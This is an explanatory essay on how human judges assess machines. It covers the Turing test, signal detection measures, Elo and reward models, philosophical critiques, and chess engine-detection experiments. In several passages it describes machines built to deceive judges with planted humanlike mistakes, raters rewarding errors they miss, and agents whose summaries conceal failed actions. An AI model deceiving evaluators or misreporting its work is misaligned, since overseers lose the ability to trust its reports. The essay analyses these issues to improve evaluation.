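# When humanlike behavior hides machine failures from human judges

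## Passing as human, and how judgements are measured

In the Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell which is the computer. It is the most famous example of a common practice. People often judge how good a machine is by how closely its behavior resembles a person's. This is appealing where no answer key exists, as with an essay or a piece of advice. But a machine can behave as people do nearly all the time and still go wrong in ways that no person would, and a judge satisfied by the resemblance may never look for those errors.

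Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, sorted tests of a system's outward behavior into three groups: human judges compare the system with people, researchers give it problems from a fixed collection, or it plays matches against other systems. The Turing test relies on human judges, and chess ratings rely on matches. Popular chatbot rankings combine these two methods by having a human judge decide each match.

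### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game. An interrogator in a separate room puts typed questions to a man and a woman to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him, and the woman tries to help him. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator must tell a person from a machine programmed to pass as human. Philosophers still disagree about what passing this test would prove.

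Turing had the players type their answers so that voice and appearance would not affect the judgement, because he saw no point in penalising a machine for its looks. He acknowledged that the same rule lets the hidden players brag as much as they like, while the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". The game therefore tests what players say about their abilities, and tests the abilities themselves only when they can be shown in conversation. Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

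Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, trace an earlier version that used chess to a report Turing wrote in 1948, which was not published until 1968. One man plays chess by messages from another room. His opponent is either a second man or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that an operator carries out by hand. Turing wrote that he had tried a form of this experiment himself, and that the player might find it quite hard to tell which opponent he faced. Both the player and his human opponent were to be "rather poor" at chess. According to Temtsin and Bartneck, one reason to choose a game like this is that a player can make imperfect moves and still be competent, or even win. Because both men are weak players, a pass would show only that a poor player could mistake the rules for another poor player.

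In his 1950 paper, Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could expose any machine with a few sums, because its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". One of his specimen questions, earlier in the paper, asks the hidden player to add 34957 to 70764. The player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* considers it unlikely that a mathematician of Turing's rank left the mistake there by accident.

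He added that a real mechanical fault would probably appear as an unsuitable choice of mistake. A dropped digit in a long sum helps the machine pass because a tired person might make the same slip. An answer of "purple" would expose the machine, but only because everyone can see that it is not an answer to a sum. A strange mistake does not expose the machine if the interrogator cannot recognise it as a mistake.

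Turing also distinguished "errors of functioning", where a fault makes the machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", where the machine runs as designed but produces a false output. He noted that a method that generalises from past cases must be expected to give false results occasionally. Most of the failures that worry users of today's AI are errors of conclusion.

Programmers have since used the tactic. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman made news as the first program to pass the test. Its makers had presented it as a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language, so judges attributed its errors and gaps to youth, as IEEE Spectrum recounts. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), however, argues that Turing ruled out such tricks. It relies on a passage in which he expected a machine that learns to acquire "human fallibility" naturally, without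 special coaching. It concludes that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, a condition Goostman would fail. A judge, though, cannot tell from the conversation whether a humanlike mistake was learned or planted.

### Two questions about one message

Suppose Anna writes to a railway company to ask when the last train leaves on Sunday, and the reply is "Hi Anna, it's the 23.10, but come early, the car park fills up!" If she considers whether a person or a program wrote this, she is making an identity judgement, and the greeting and the tip about the car park are relevant evidence. If she considers whether the last train really leaves at 23.10, she is making an error judgement, for which only the timetable is relevant. Neither judgement determines the other, because a clerk can misread the timetable and a program can read it correctly.

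If Anna does no better than chance at telling the program from a clerk, the program is indistinguishable from a clerk for her, in exchanges of this kind. Its success depends on what she could perceive, and she could not see the timetable. A wrong time would expose the program only if she knew it was wrong, and even then she might conclude that a careless human had answered, as a reader of Turing's sum might.

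Good clerks mostly get train times right, so a program that resembled them in every respect, including accuracy, would be right about as often. But to establish that resemblance, a judge would have to check the program's accuracy, which already means making the error judgement.

The competence that matters to Anna is doing the task correctly across the conditions in which people will use the system, including rare ones. Hernández-Orallo gives two ways of adding up results, which treat rare failures differently. Average-case performance weights each problem by how often it comes up, while worst-case performance is the lowest score on any problem. A program that answered every ordinary question correctly but always failed on public holidays, which account for one question in a thousand, would have an average score of 99.9 per cent and a worst-case score of zero. A five-minute conversation would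 probably not reveal the problem. A recurring failure like this is called a failure mode, and it is brittle when a small change in conditions, here the date, turns good performance into bad.

### Measuring a judge

The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of either judgement because it combines how well the judge can tell the cases apart with which answer the judge leans towards when unsure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the perception of faint stimuli, separates the two. It treats one kind of case as the signal and the other as noise. The signal is the machine in an identity judgement and the error in an error judgement.

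| Outcome | Identity judgement | Error judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | a machine recognised as a machine | a wrong output reported as wrong |
| Miss | a machine taken for a person | a wrong output accepted (a wrong approval) |
| False alarm | a person taken for a machine | a correct output reported as wrong |
| Correct rejection | a person recognised as a person | a correct output accepted |

Some papers call a wrong approval a "false positive" because the rater gave a positive verdict, but it is a miss when the error is treated as the signal to detect.

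Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the model behind these measures. Each case gives the judge some amount of evidence, such as how suspicious an answer feels. The amount varies from case to case, following one bell curve for noise cases and another, with a higher average, for signal cases. The judge reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The hit rate is the share of the signal curve above that threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the noise curve above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The judge can get more hits and fewer false alarms at once only if the curves overlap less.

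Two formulas recover the distance between the curves and the place of the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the signal and noise curves, and a value of zero means that the judge cannot tell signal from noise. The criterion, c, measures the judge's bias: zero is neutral, a negative value means readiness to report a signal, and a positive value means reluctance. When the signal is an error, a rater with a positive c leans towards approval.

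Take two invented raters, Ruth and Sam, who each check the same 200 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Percentage correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Sam | 62 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 80% | 2.36 | +0.87 |

Sam tells right answers from wrong ones better than Ruth does, but he misses 38 errors to her 20 because he flags an answer only when he is very sure. The model predicts that at a neutral threshold he would catch about 88 of the 100 errors and flag about 12 correct answers. Ruth could also catch 88 by being more suspicious, but she would then flag about 31 correct answers. Sam would therefore benefit from being told to be stricter, while Ruth needs better evidence, such as a source to check against or more knowledge of the subject.

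The difference between sensitivity and leaning matters in practice. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their leaning changes while their sensitivity stays the same. Radiologists who read the same X-ray differently also differed partly in leaning. The profession responded by having them examine all images with a low threshold first, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

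The formulas require judgements of both people and programs. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a memory test that contains only faces the participant has seen before. A participant who answers "yes" every time scores 100 per cent, whether from perfect memory or from a habit of saying yes. Similarly, the share of judges who took a program for a person is hard to interpret without the share who took a person for a program. The formulas also assume that the curves are normal and equally wide, which researchers cannot check with a plain yes-or-no experiment. If the assumption fails, d′ shifts with the judge's leaning, so small differences in d′ between groups with very different leanings should be interpreted with caution.

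Forced choice avoids the threshold. The judge sees one signal and one noise item side by side and picks the signal. The share of correct picks measures sensitivity directly, and chance is 50 per cent. The imitation game has this form because the interrogator must assign X and Y. Under the same assumptions, the share correct equals the proportion of a standard normal curve below d′ divided by the square root of two, so a score of 70 per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74. A machine could thus fulfil Turing's forecast while interrogators still told it from a person well above chance, and it would be indistinguishable only if their score fell to 50 per cent.

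### Elo ratings, engines and blunders

Chess supplies a measure of strength that AI researchers have borrowed. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating that players earn from results alone. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Only the difference between the ratings matters. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. After each game the rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the chess federation sets. With K at 10, a player who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains 7.6 points. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, gives the international federation's values as 40 for newcomers and 10 for seasoned players above 2,400.

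The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, puts the grandmaster threshold at a rating of 2,500 and counts only 13 people who have ever reached 2,800. The best chess engines exceed 3,600. The rating formula gives a human rated 800 points below an engine an expected score of one point in a hundred games.

The formula is an approximation, and it errs differently for people and machines. Berg compared its predictions with about 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 between engines. The formula ignores the advantage of moving first, which was worth about 35 points to a human and 39 to an engine. Much weaker players did somewhat better than predicted among people but worse among engines. A rating also reduces all of a player's games to one number, so it does not record whether the player lost under slow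 pressure or through a single absurd move.

A classic chess engine has two parts, a search function and an evaluation function (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). The search function looks ahead through possible continuations, and the evaluation function scores how good each resulting position is. Stockfish is an engine built for strength, while Maia is trained to choose the moves that human players would choose.

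Strong engines make it possible to judge mistakes in chess almost objectively, which is not possible in most conversation. Analysts compare the value of a player's move with that of the engine's best move and express the loss in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In the University at Buffalo notes, any loss of a quarter of a pawn or more is an error. A blunder is a much larger loss, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it and lose nothing in return. The line between an error and a blunder is a convention that varies among analysts.

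### Preferences as a score and as a lesson

The rating methods used for board games also work for other comparisons. Wixted recounts that in 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone saw how people's choices between two brands could place the brands on a scale. The larger the share of people who prefer one brand, the farther apart the two are. Preference evaluation applies this to AI models. A user types a request, two models answer, usually with their names hidden, and the user picks the better answer. The organisers treat each vote as a game and fit a rating to every model, often on the Elo scale. A 200-point Elo lead means users prefer the higher-rated model about 76 per cent of the time.

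Developers also use such choices to train models, in a method with the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form a language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and human raters say which they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number r such that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

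1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Elo formula in other units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 rating points. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-reward answers more likely, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model stands in for the raters because training requires far more answers than they could read.

Turing described a "child machine" in which rewards made the behavior that preceded them more likely and punishments made it less likely. He experimented with the idea but did not consider the experiment a real success. He wrote that one could regard learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher". That behavior can include errors the teacher overlooks.

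A preference vote resembles forced choice, but the rater picks the better answer instead of the wrong one. The vote produces a winner even if both answers are wrong. A rater who doesn't notice an error has to choose by what is visible, perhaps clarity, length or a friendly tone. If the rater picks the answer with the error, the vote raises that model's rating in a ranking, and in training it makes similar answers more likely. How often raters overlook errors is a question for experiments.

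AI agents are harder to judge than chatbots because they use tools to carry out a task over many steps, while a chatbot gives a single answer. An agent asked to arrange a trip may search timetables, compare prices, fill in forms and pay. The person rating it often sees little more than the final message and the ticket, so a courteous summary can hide a wrong date entered at an early step.

The same two measures apply to judgements that agents make. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied whether language models recognise when a situation calls for action, counting a warranted action as a hit and an unwarranted one as a false alarm. On a benchmark of tool-use decisions, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. The gemma model seldom used the tool, even where it should have, while the Phi model used it in most cases, including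 many where it should not have. Their sensitivity was about equal, but their leanings were opposite. This difference matters to users, who tend to notice when a task is left undone but may not notice an unwarranted action until its effects appear.

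## What passing as human can and cannot prove

Philosophers have mostly asked whether a machine that passes Turing's test must be intelligent. Whether it is competent is a narrower question, since a system can do a job correctly even if no one has settled whether it thinks. But the same arguments apply to both questions, because they concern how much a judge can infer about a machine from what it says in a conversation.

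### Dennett's case for the unrestricted test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of inferring a machine's abilities from its success in the test. In an unrestricted test, the interrogator may raise any subject and follow any answer with another question. An interrogator might ask for a joke about a dentist, then ask why it is funny, then ask for a version that would suit a five-year-old. In *Can Machines Think?*, Dennett (1985) argues that people typically underestimate how hard this is by orders of magnitude, and that once they appreciate the difficulty they will see how unlikely any computer is to pass. Programmers cannot prepare for every line of questioning, so a machine that keeps answering well probably has the abilities its answers seem to show.

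Dennett compared the Turing test to a quick test for a great city, which checks whether a visitor on any given day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and watch a professional match. These things don't make a city great, but a city that offers all of them almost certainly offers much more. A small town could pass by hiring an orchestra and borrowing a painting, but then passing would no longer be evidence of greatness. A small sample of behavior supports a large conclusion only if nobody has prepared that sample for the test.

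*Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary posted to an early online discussion group, reports that Dennett's essay found the unrestricted test "plenty strong if well used" and weakened versions of it everywhere. Eugene Goostman passed a weakened version, because its persona, a 13-year-old boy writing in a second language, gave it an excuse for not following most subjects very far. Dennett also denied that Turing had meant the test as a working tool of scientific psychology. He thought Turing wanted to stop an unproductive argument by proposing a test hard enough to satisfy any sceptic. Dennett's defence of the test therefore gives little support to the modern habit of ranking products by short conversations with untrained judges.

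In *Turing's Brainchild*, a commentary on Turing's paper, Dennett likened the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns unreliable judgements into indisputable results. The comparison holds for whether the interrogator was fooled but not for why, as Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) point out in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*. Even if a machine passed reliably, observers could not tell whether it was intelligent or whether the interrogator had not been clever enough to ask informative questions.

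### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block allowed that a good judge might reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish style", but he worried more about judges who accept mindless ones. His example was Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA, which imitates a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program finds the word "father", which ranks above "everybody" on its list of key words, and prints a stock question about fathers. If it finds no key word, it may return to an earlier remark. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

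Block removed the judge from the test because a defender could reply that better judges would solve the problem. He assumed for the sake of argument that someone had defined a "sensible" reply, and considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He then described an unintelligent machine with that capacity.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a very large team listing every one in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its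 fourth sentence. It can continue like this for the whole hour, whatever the subject. Block said the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had thought of every clever remark it makes. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior.

He used a chess example to answer the possible objection that he had merely changed the meaning of the word. A player named Jones faces two grandmasters at once, playing Black against one and White against the other. Jones repeats each grandmaster's moves against the other, and so plays brilliantly on both boards. Anyone who learns the method stops treating the games as evidence of Jones's ability.

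The obvious objection to Block's memorising machine is its size, which Block calculated himself. If English has 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's test needs a hundred of them, the machine's list would contain 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is, and that a counterexample to such a claim only has to be conceivable. This reply works against a definition, but it is much less effective against Dennett, who could restrict his claim to machines that someone could build. In *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, Shieber (2014) used the physical size of a memorising machine's storage and the density of the information in it to calculate the longest test the machine could get through. The calculations support a paper in which he argued that no such machine can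 pass.

Block also denied that the length of the test mattered. His machine can only handle tests up to some maximum length, but people have a limit too, because they die. A critic could instead define intelligence as the capacity to continue indefinitely under ideal conditions, with unlimited memory and no boredom. But that definition refers to inner mechanisms, and Block's point was that those mechanisms matter.

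*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) observes that most philosophers accept that passing the Turing test is not sufficient for intelligence, yet many feel it would be perverse to deny intelligence to a machine that passed a full test. One way to reconcile these convictions is James Moor's view, discussed in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, that a pass is evidence of intelligence rather than a definition of it. On this view, passing a rigorous test gives good grounds for inferring intelligence, but an observer can withdraw the inference if the machine turns out to use a lookup table or later performs badly.

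Block also made a less famous suggestion that matters more to the question of competence than his giant table does. Real people in a long test misread sentences, get bored, ramble and complain, so a machine that had only to match them might manage with a much smaller table and some of ELIZA's tricks. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rejects this suggestion and insists that anyone who uses the argument must keep the table exhaustive, because a vaguely imagined set of tricks proves nothing. He has a point about the philosophical argument, since nobody has shown that the tricks would suffice. But while the exhaustive table never gives a senseless reply within the hour it covers, the smaller machine would fail whenever a conversation left its table, and an interrogator used to careless people might overlook the failure.

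Even the exhaustive table could give wrong train times, because its programmers select replies for being sensible, and a sensible reply can be false. Block conceded that the machine would have no information about events after its replies were recorded, and suggested that the programmers imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had missed the past twenty-five years. A machine playing this character could chat convincingly with Anna about trains without being able to tell her when the last one leaves on Sunday.

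### French's seagulls

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Robert French (1990) agreed with Turing that a machine able to pass the test would be intelligent. But he thought the test was too hard to be useful, because it would exclude almost every intelligent thing that is not human.

French illustrated this with an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there fail to define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a pair of radar screens. Their test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet airplanes, bats and probably every bird except the local seagulls. It tests for flying like a seagull, just as the Turing test, in his view, tests for thinking like a human being.

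French supported the comparison with what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal associations people build up over a lifetime without noticing. The interrogator might ask the candidates to rate from 0 to 10 how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Neither word exists, so a machine cannot look it up. People find the cereal name awful because it calls up words like "ugh" and "blob", while "Flugly" also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". The interrogator puts such questions to a sample of people the day before the test, then picks as human the candidate whose ratings are closer to their average. The interrogator could also compare reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread", and a machine would have to reproduce thousands of such differences.

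French argued that no rule could exclude these questions, even though they seem to have nothing to do with intelligence, because ordinary questions depend on the same associations. A person rating dry leaves as a hiding place draws on memories of autumn and childhood that no definition of leaves contains. Even bodily differences would show in typed answers alone. French imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees. An interrogator could detect it because its experience of bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors would be so different from ours.

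Ten years later French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, still held that no computer could pass a rigorous test without having experienced the world as people do. Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body could answer subcognitive questions using statistics from a very large collection of text. His reply looks stronger now that developers train language models on enormous amounts of text. A program can pick up many of the associations people have with teddy bears and autumn leaves from what they write about them.

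French was probably too confident about which machines could pass, but his account of what the test detects has held up better. An interrogator who unmasks a machine by its rating of the invented word "Flugly" has found a difference that does not affect the machine's usefulness. And if a program can acquire humanlike associations from text, then seeming human is weaker evidence of other human abilities than Dennett supposed. The program may have learned many of those abilities from text too, but a judge would need to check them separately.

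### What indistinguishability would guarantee

The philosophical dispute concerns intelligence, which resists measurement. For failures, a short calculation gives an exact answer.

Suppose a judge reads one transcript at a time, half of them from people and half from a machine, and says which source produced each. The best possible judge, who uses every difference between the two sets, is right with probability (1 + T)/2, where T is the total variation distance between the human and machine transcripts. T is zero if even this judge can only guess, and one if this judge is never wrong.

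Now take any failure that is visible in a transcript, such as an answer that contradicts itself. Let it appear in a share h of the human transcripts and a larger share m of the machine's. A simple judge could answer "machine" on seeing the failure and "person" otherwise. This judge is right about a share m of the machine's transcripts and a share 1 − h of the human ones, so with equal numbers of each the chance of being right is

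½m + ½(1 − h) = (1 + m − h)/2

The best possible judge does at least as well, so (1 + T)/2 is at least (1 + m − h)/2, and therefore

m − h ≤ T

The rate of any visible failure in the machine's transcripts can exceed its rate in the human ones by at most T. If the best judge is right 55 per cent of the time, T is 0.10, so a failure that appears in 0.1 per cent of human transcripts could appear in up to 10.1 per cent of the machine's. It can reach that limit because this one failure could account for the whole difference between the two sets.

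| Best possible judge is right | T | Highest possible machine rate for a failure seen in 0.1% of human transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 50.05% | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 10.1% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 40.1% |

The same bound holds when the judge sees a person's transcript and a machine's side by side, as in the imitation game. The judge can ignore one of them, so the best possible score is at least as high as with a single transcript. A limit calculated from that score is therefore still valid, though it may be looser than necessary.

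Shieber (2004), in his *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the test, objected that it yields only success or failure, with no useful notion of almost passing. T provides one, but a near pass has to be very close to perfect because the bound limits the difference between two rates, not their ratio. In the 55 per cent case, the machine could fail about a hundred times as often as people. To guarantee that it fails at most twice as often, T would have to be no more than 0.001, which means the best judge could be right no more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Establishing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2.7 million judgements, even if the best judge scored exactly 50 per cent in the experiment.

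### Where the guarantee stops

The judges in an experiment are students, volunteers or paid raters rather than the best possible judge, so their scores show only that T is at least a certain size. If they are right 55 per cent of the time, T is at least 0.10, but it could be close to one. ELIZA was good at fooling people in short conversations, but Block noted that it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. A safety guarantee needs an upper limit on T, which no judge's score provides. A judge's failure to detect the machine therefore does not prove that there is no difference. Reliable detection does prove that a difference exists, although it may be as harmless as a dislike of the name "Flugly".

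T also depends on which situations the transcripts cover. The program in the railway example always fails on public holidays, which account for one question in a thousand. If the test conversations follow the same pattern, this failure adds at most 0.001 to T, so the program could fail on every holiday even if the best judge were right only 50.05 per cent of the time. If the test takes place in a week without holidays, the failure adds nothing. More generally, when a situation makes up a share s of the transcripts, the machine's failure rate within it can exceed the human rate by as much as T/s. With T at 0.10, the machine could fail every time in a situation that makes up a tenth of the transcripts or less.

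The best possible judge may know the timetable, so a wrong departure time counts as visible. Other failures leave no trace in the words. An agent may write "I have booked you on the 23.10" whether the booking succeeded, failed or went through for the wrong date. The sentence could match a clerk's perfectly in every case, and T would be zero. For the bound to cover such failures, the judge would need a longer transcript that includes the agent's actions and their effects.

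Finally, the bound compares the machine with whichever people took part. If they make a certain mistake in 3 per cent of transcripts, a perfectly indistinguishable machine makes it in 3 per cent too. That rate may be unacceptable in a system that serves far more customers than any clerk could. The human standard may also be low, as in Turing's early chess game. Performing better than people also makes a machine distinguishable from them. A machine that made no mistakes would be easier to detect than one that erred at the human rate, which is why Turing expected programmers to add some. Sugawara and Tsugita recount that a winner of the Loebner competition, an annual contest based on Turing's test, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Judges in the same contest mistook a person for a machine because the person had written long, well-made, informative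 paragraphs.

### Encoding and readout

A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person for two different reasons, which *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi et al., 2026) calls a failure of encoding and a failure of readout. In a failure of encoding, human and machine outputs overlap so closely that the text contains no information about its source. T is then zero or nearly zero, and a more skilful judge would do no better. In a failure of readout, the text contains the information but the judge does not extract or use it, so T may be large even though the judge scores 50 per cent. Only a failure of encoding provides the guarantee, and the judge's score alone cannot show which failure has occurred.

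Zhao and colleagues first trained a statistical model to predict the source of a text from features such as its length, typing errors, punctuation, redundancy and tone. The model's accuracy measures how much information those features carry about the source. They then trained other models to predict, from the same features, which text a judge would choose. Comparing the two kinds of model shows whether judges relied on informative features and whether they linked those features to the correct source. A judge might notice that length matters, for example, but do worse than chance by attributing the longer answers to people when they come from the machine. The researchers also tested whether judges could report which features had guided them. In their experiments, the texts contained far more information about their source than human judges extracted.

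Their method can prove that answers contain information about their source, but not that they contain none, because a model that relies on punctuation and length will miss a difference in the quality of the reasoning. The model's accuracy therefore gives another lower bound on T, usually a better one than human judges provide. A high score for the model also doesn't show that the machine giving the answers is incompetent, since typing errors and punctuation can reveal the source of a correct answer.

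The distinction is equally useful for error judgements. When an agent's polite summary hides a wrong date in a booking form, the rater never sees the error. Showing the rater the form would help, but more careful reading of the summary would not. If the wrong date appears in the summary and the rater does not compare it with the request, more careful reading or a checklist would help. In both cases the rater wrongly approves the booking, and the approval does not show the cause.

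### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfect judge can detect a failure only if it happens during the test. Suppose that a system fails in 1 per cent of runs, where a run is one complete conversation or task, and that runs are independent. About 82 per cent of 20-run tests would then contain no failures (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). If a million people each used the system for one run a day, it would fail about ten thousand times a day.

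Raters who miss errors make this worse. A rater who catches 40 per cent of failures reports one in only 0.4 per cent of runs, and the chance of a clean report after 20 runs rises to 0.92. The general formula is

chance of a clean report = (1 − q × f)^n

where f is the failure rate, q is the rater's hit rate and n is the number of runs.

An evaluator can also use the formula in reverse, to find how many clean runs justify trust. The usual standard is 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a system with the unacceptable failure rate would produce a clean report at most 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, a perfect rater needs about 300 runs with no reported failures, and the rater with a 40 per cent hit rate needs about 750. The number of runs is roughly 3 divided by the product of the hit rate and the failure rate to be excluded, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes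 about 3,000 clean runs with a perfect rater and 7,500 with the weaker one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs, perfect rater | Clean runs, rater who catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | about 150 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 750 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 7,500 |

A test that finds few failures can also leave the true failure rate uncertain. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, designed a test of how well people work with an AI assistant, and needed to know how often a candidate could pass by simply handing in the AI's output. In their grading tests, one such copier in 155 reached the passing standard. That is a rate of 0.6 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Peh and colleagues use binomial bounds like this one to decide how many simulated runs each question needs.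 They also require a new estimate whenever the model or the wording of a question changes, because the old runs used a different model or wording.

These figures assume that the runs resemble real use and that the rater has the same chance of catching every failure. The second assumption is less likely to hold. A rater who catches 40 per cent of failures overall may catch all the misspelled names and none of the invented legal citations. In that case q is zero for the citations, and no number of clean runs would put an upper limit on how often they occur. Evaluators can estimate q by planting known errors among the outputs, but the estimate holds only for the kinds of error they plant, and they are least likely to think of errors that no person would make.

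### Where a rater should set the threshold

Signal detection theory also gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging an output is worthwhile when the expected cost of approving it exceeds the expected cost of flagging it. This happens when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

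β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Under the bell-curve model described earlier, the best criterion is

c = ln β / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. If half the outputs are wrong and both mistakes cost the same, β is 1 and the best criterion is zero, which is neutral. When errors become rarer, β rises and the rater should become more reluctant to flag. When misses become more expensive, β falls and the rater should become readier.

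Ruth and Sam, the two invented raters, have sensitivities of 1.68 and 2.36. Suppose only 1 per cent of the outputs they now check are wrong, and each rater uses the best criterion given how serious each kind of error is.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Ruth's best c | Errors Ruth catches | Sam's best c | Errors Sam catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 2.74 | 3% | 1.95 | 22% |
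| 10 times as high | 1.36 | 30% | 0.97 | 58% |
| 99 times as high | 0 | 80% | 0 | 88% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, Ruth does best by approving almost everything, and she catches only 3 errors in 100. She does this because her evidence is too weak to outweigh the knowledge that 99 outputs in 100 are correct, not because she is careless. A neutral criterion is right for her only when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With that criterion, in 10,000 outputs she would catch 80 of the 100 errors but also flag about 1,980 correct outputs, so only about one flag in 26 would be justified.

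The formula also applies to judging whether a writer is human or a machine. In Turing's game half the candidates are machines, so it makes sense for the interrogator to lean towards neither answer. Someone reading ordinary messages, who expects perhaps one in a hundred to come from a machine, has good reason to judge nearly all of them human. The same machine will therefore pass more easily in ordinary messages than in the test.

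Experiments are needed to show how far real raters adjust their thresholds when errors are rare, but the formula already reveals a conflict of interest, because raters set their thresholds according to what they themselves stand to lose. A rater paid a fixed sum per item loses time by investigating a suspicious answer and loses nothing by approving a wrong one, while the person who later relies on that answer suffers all the harm from the missed error.

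## Experiments in which chess players guess whether their opponent is an engine

In the version of the imitation game that Turing described in 1948, the judge plays chess against the hidden opponent. Temtsin and Bartneck point out that this suits experiments because players can send moves as text and the judge sees each contestant's play directly. Researchers can also check the moves with an engine afterwards to measure how well each opponent played, regardless of what the judge believed. At Delft University of Technology, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter had 24 chess players face a person and three programs without knowing which was which (*Turing Tests in Chess*, 2024).

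### How the programs choose their moves

Stockfish at full strength searches far ahead and plays the move it evaluates as best. For the weakened version, the Delft researchers set the engine's built-in skill level to 4 out of 20. The program still calculates like a strong engine but occasionally plays a lower-ranked move, so excellent moves alternate with errors that have no obvious cause.

Another way to weaken an engine is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this makes an engine play more like a weak human. They measured how often each of 15 versions of Stockfish, set to different search depths, picked the move that a human had played. The stronger versions were better at predicting players of almost every level, whereas the shallow versions should have predicted weak players best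 if a shallow search resembled weak play. An engine and a person can therefore lose equally often while making quite different mistakes.

The same researchers built Maia to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their good moves. They took the neural network design of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, and trained it on games between people on the website Lichess. For any position, Maia estimates how likely a human player is to choose each move. It does not search ahead, so it can play a blunder that people at its level would probably play. Its nine versions cover ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each is best at predicting players near its own level. *Assessing perceived Humanness of Artificial Intelligence in Chess* (Koerts, 2024), the master's thesis behind the Delft article, reports that Maia matches human moves about 51 to 53 per cent of the time at its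 best, compared with 41 per cent for Stockfish.

### What later programs added

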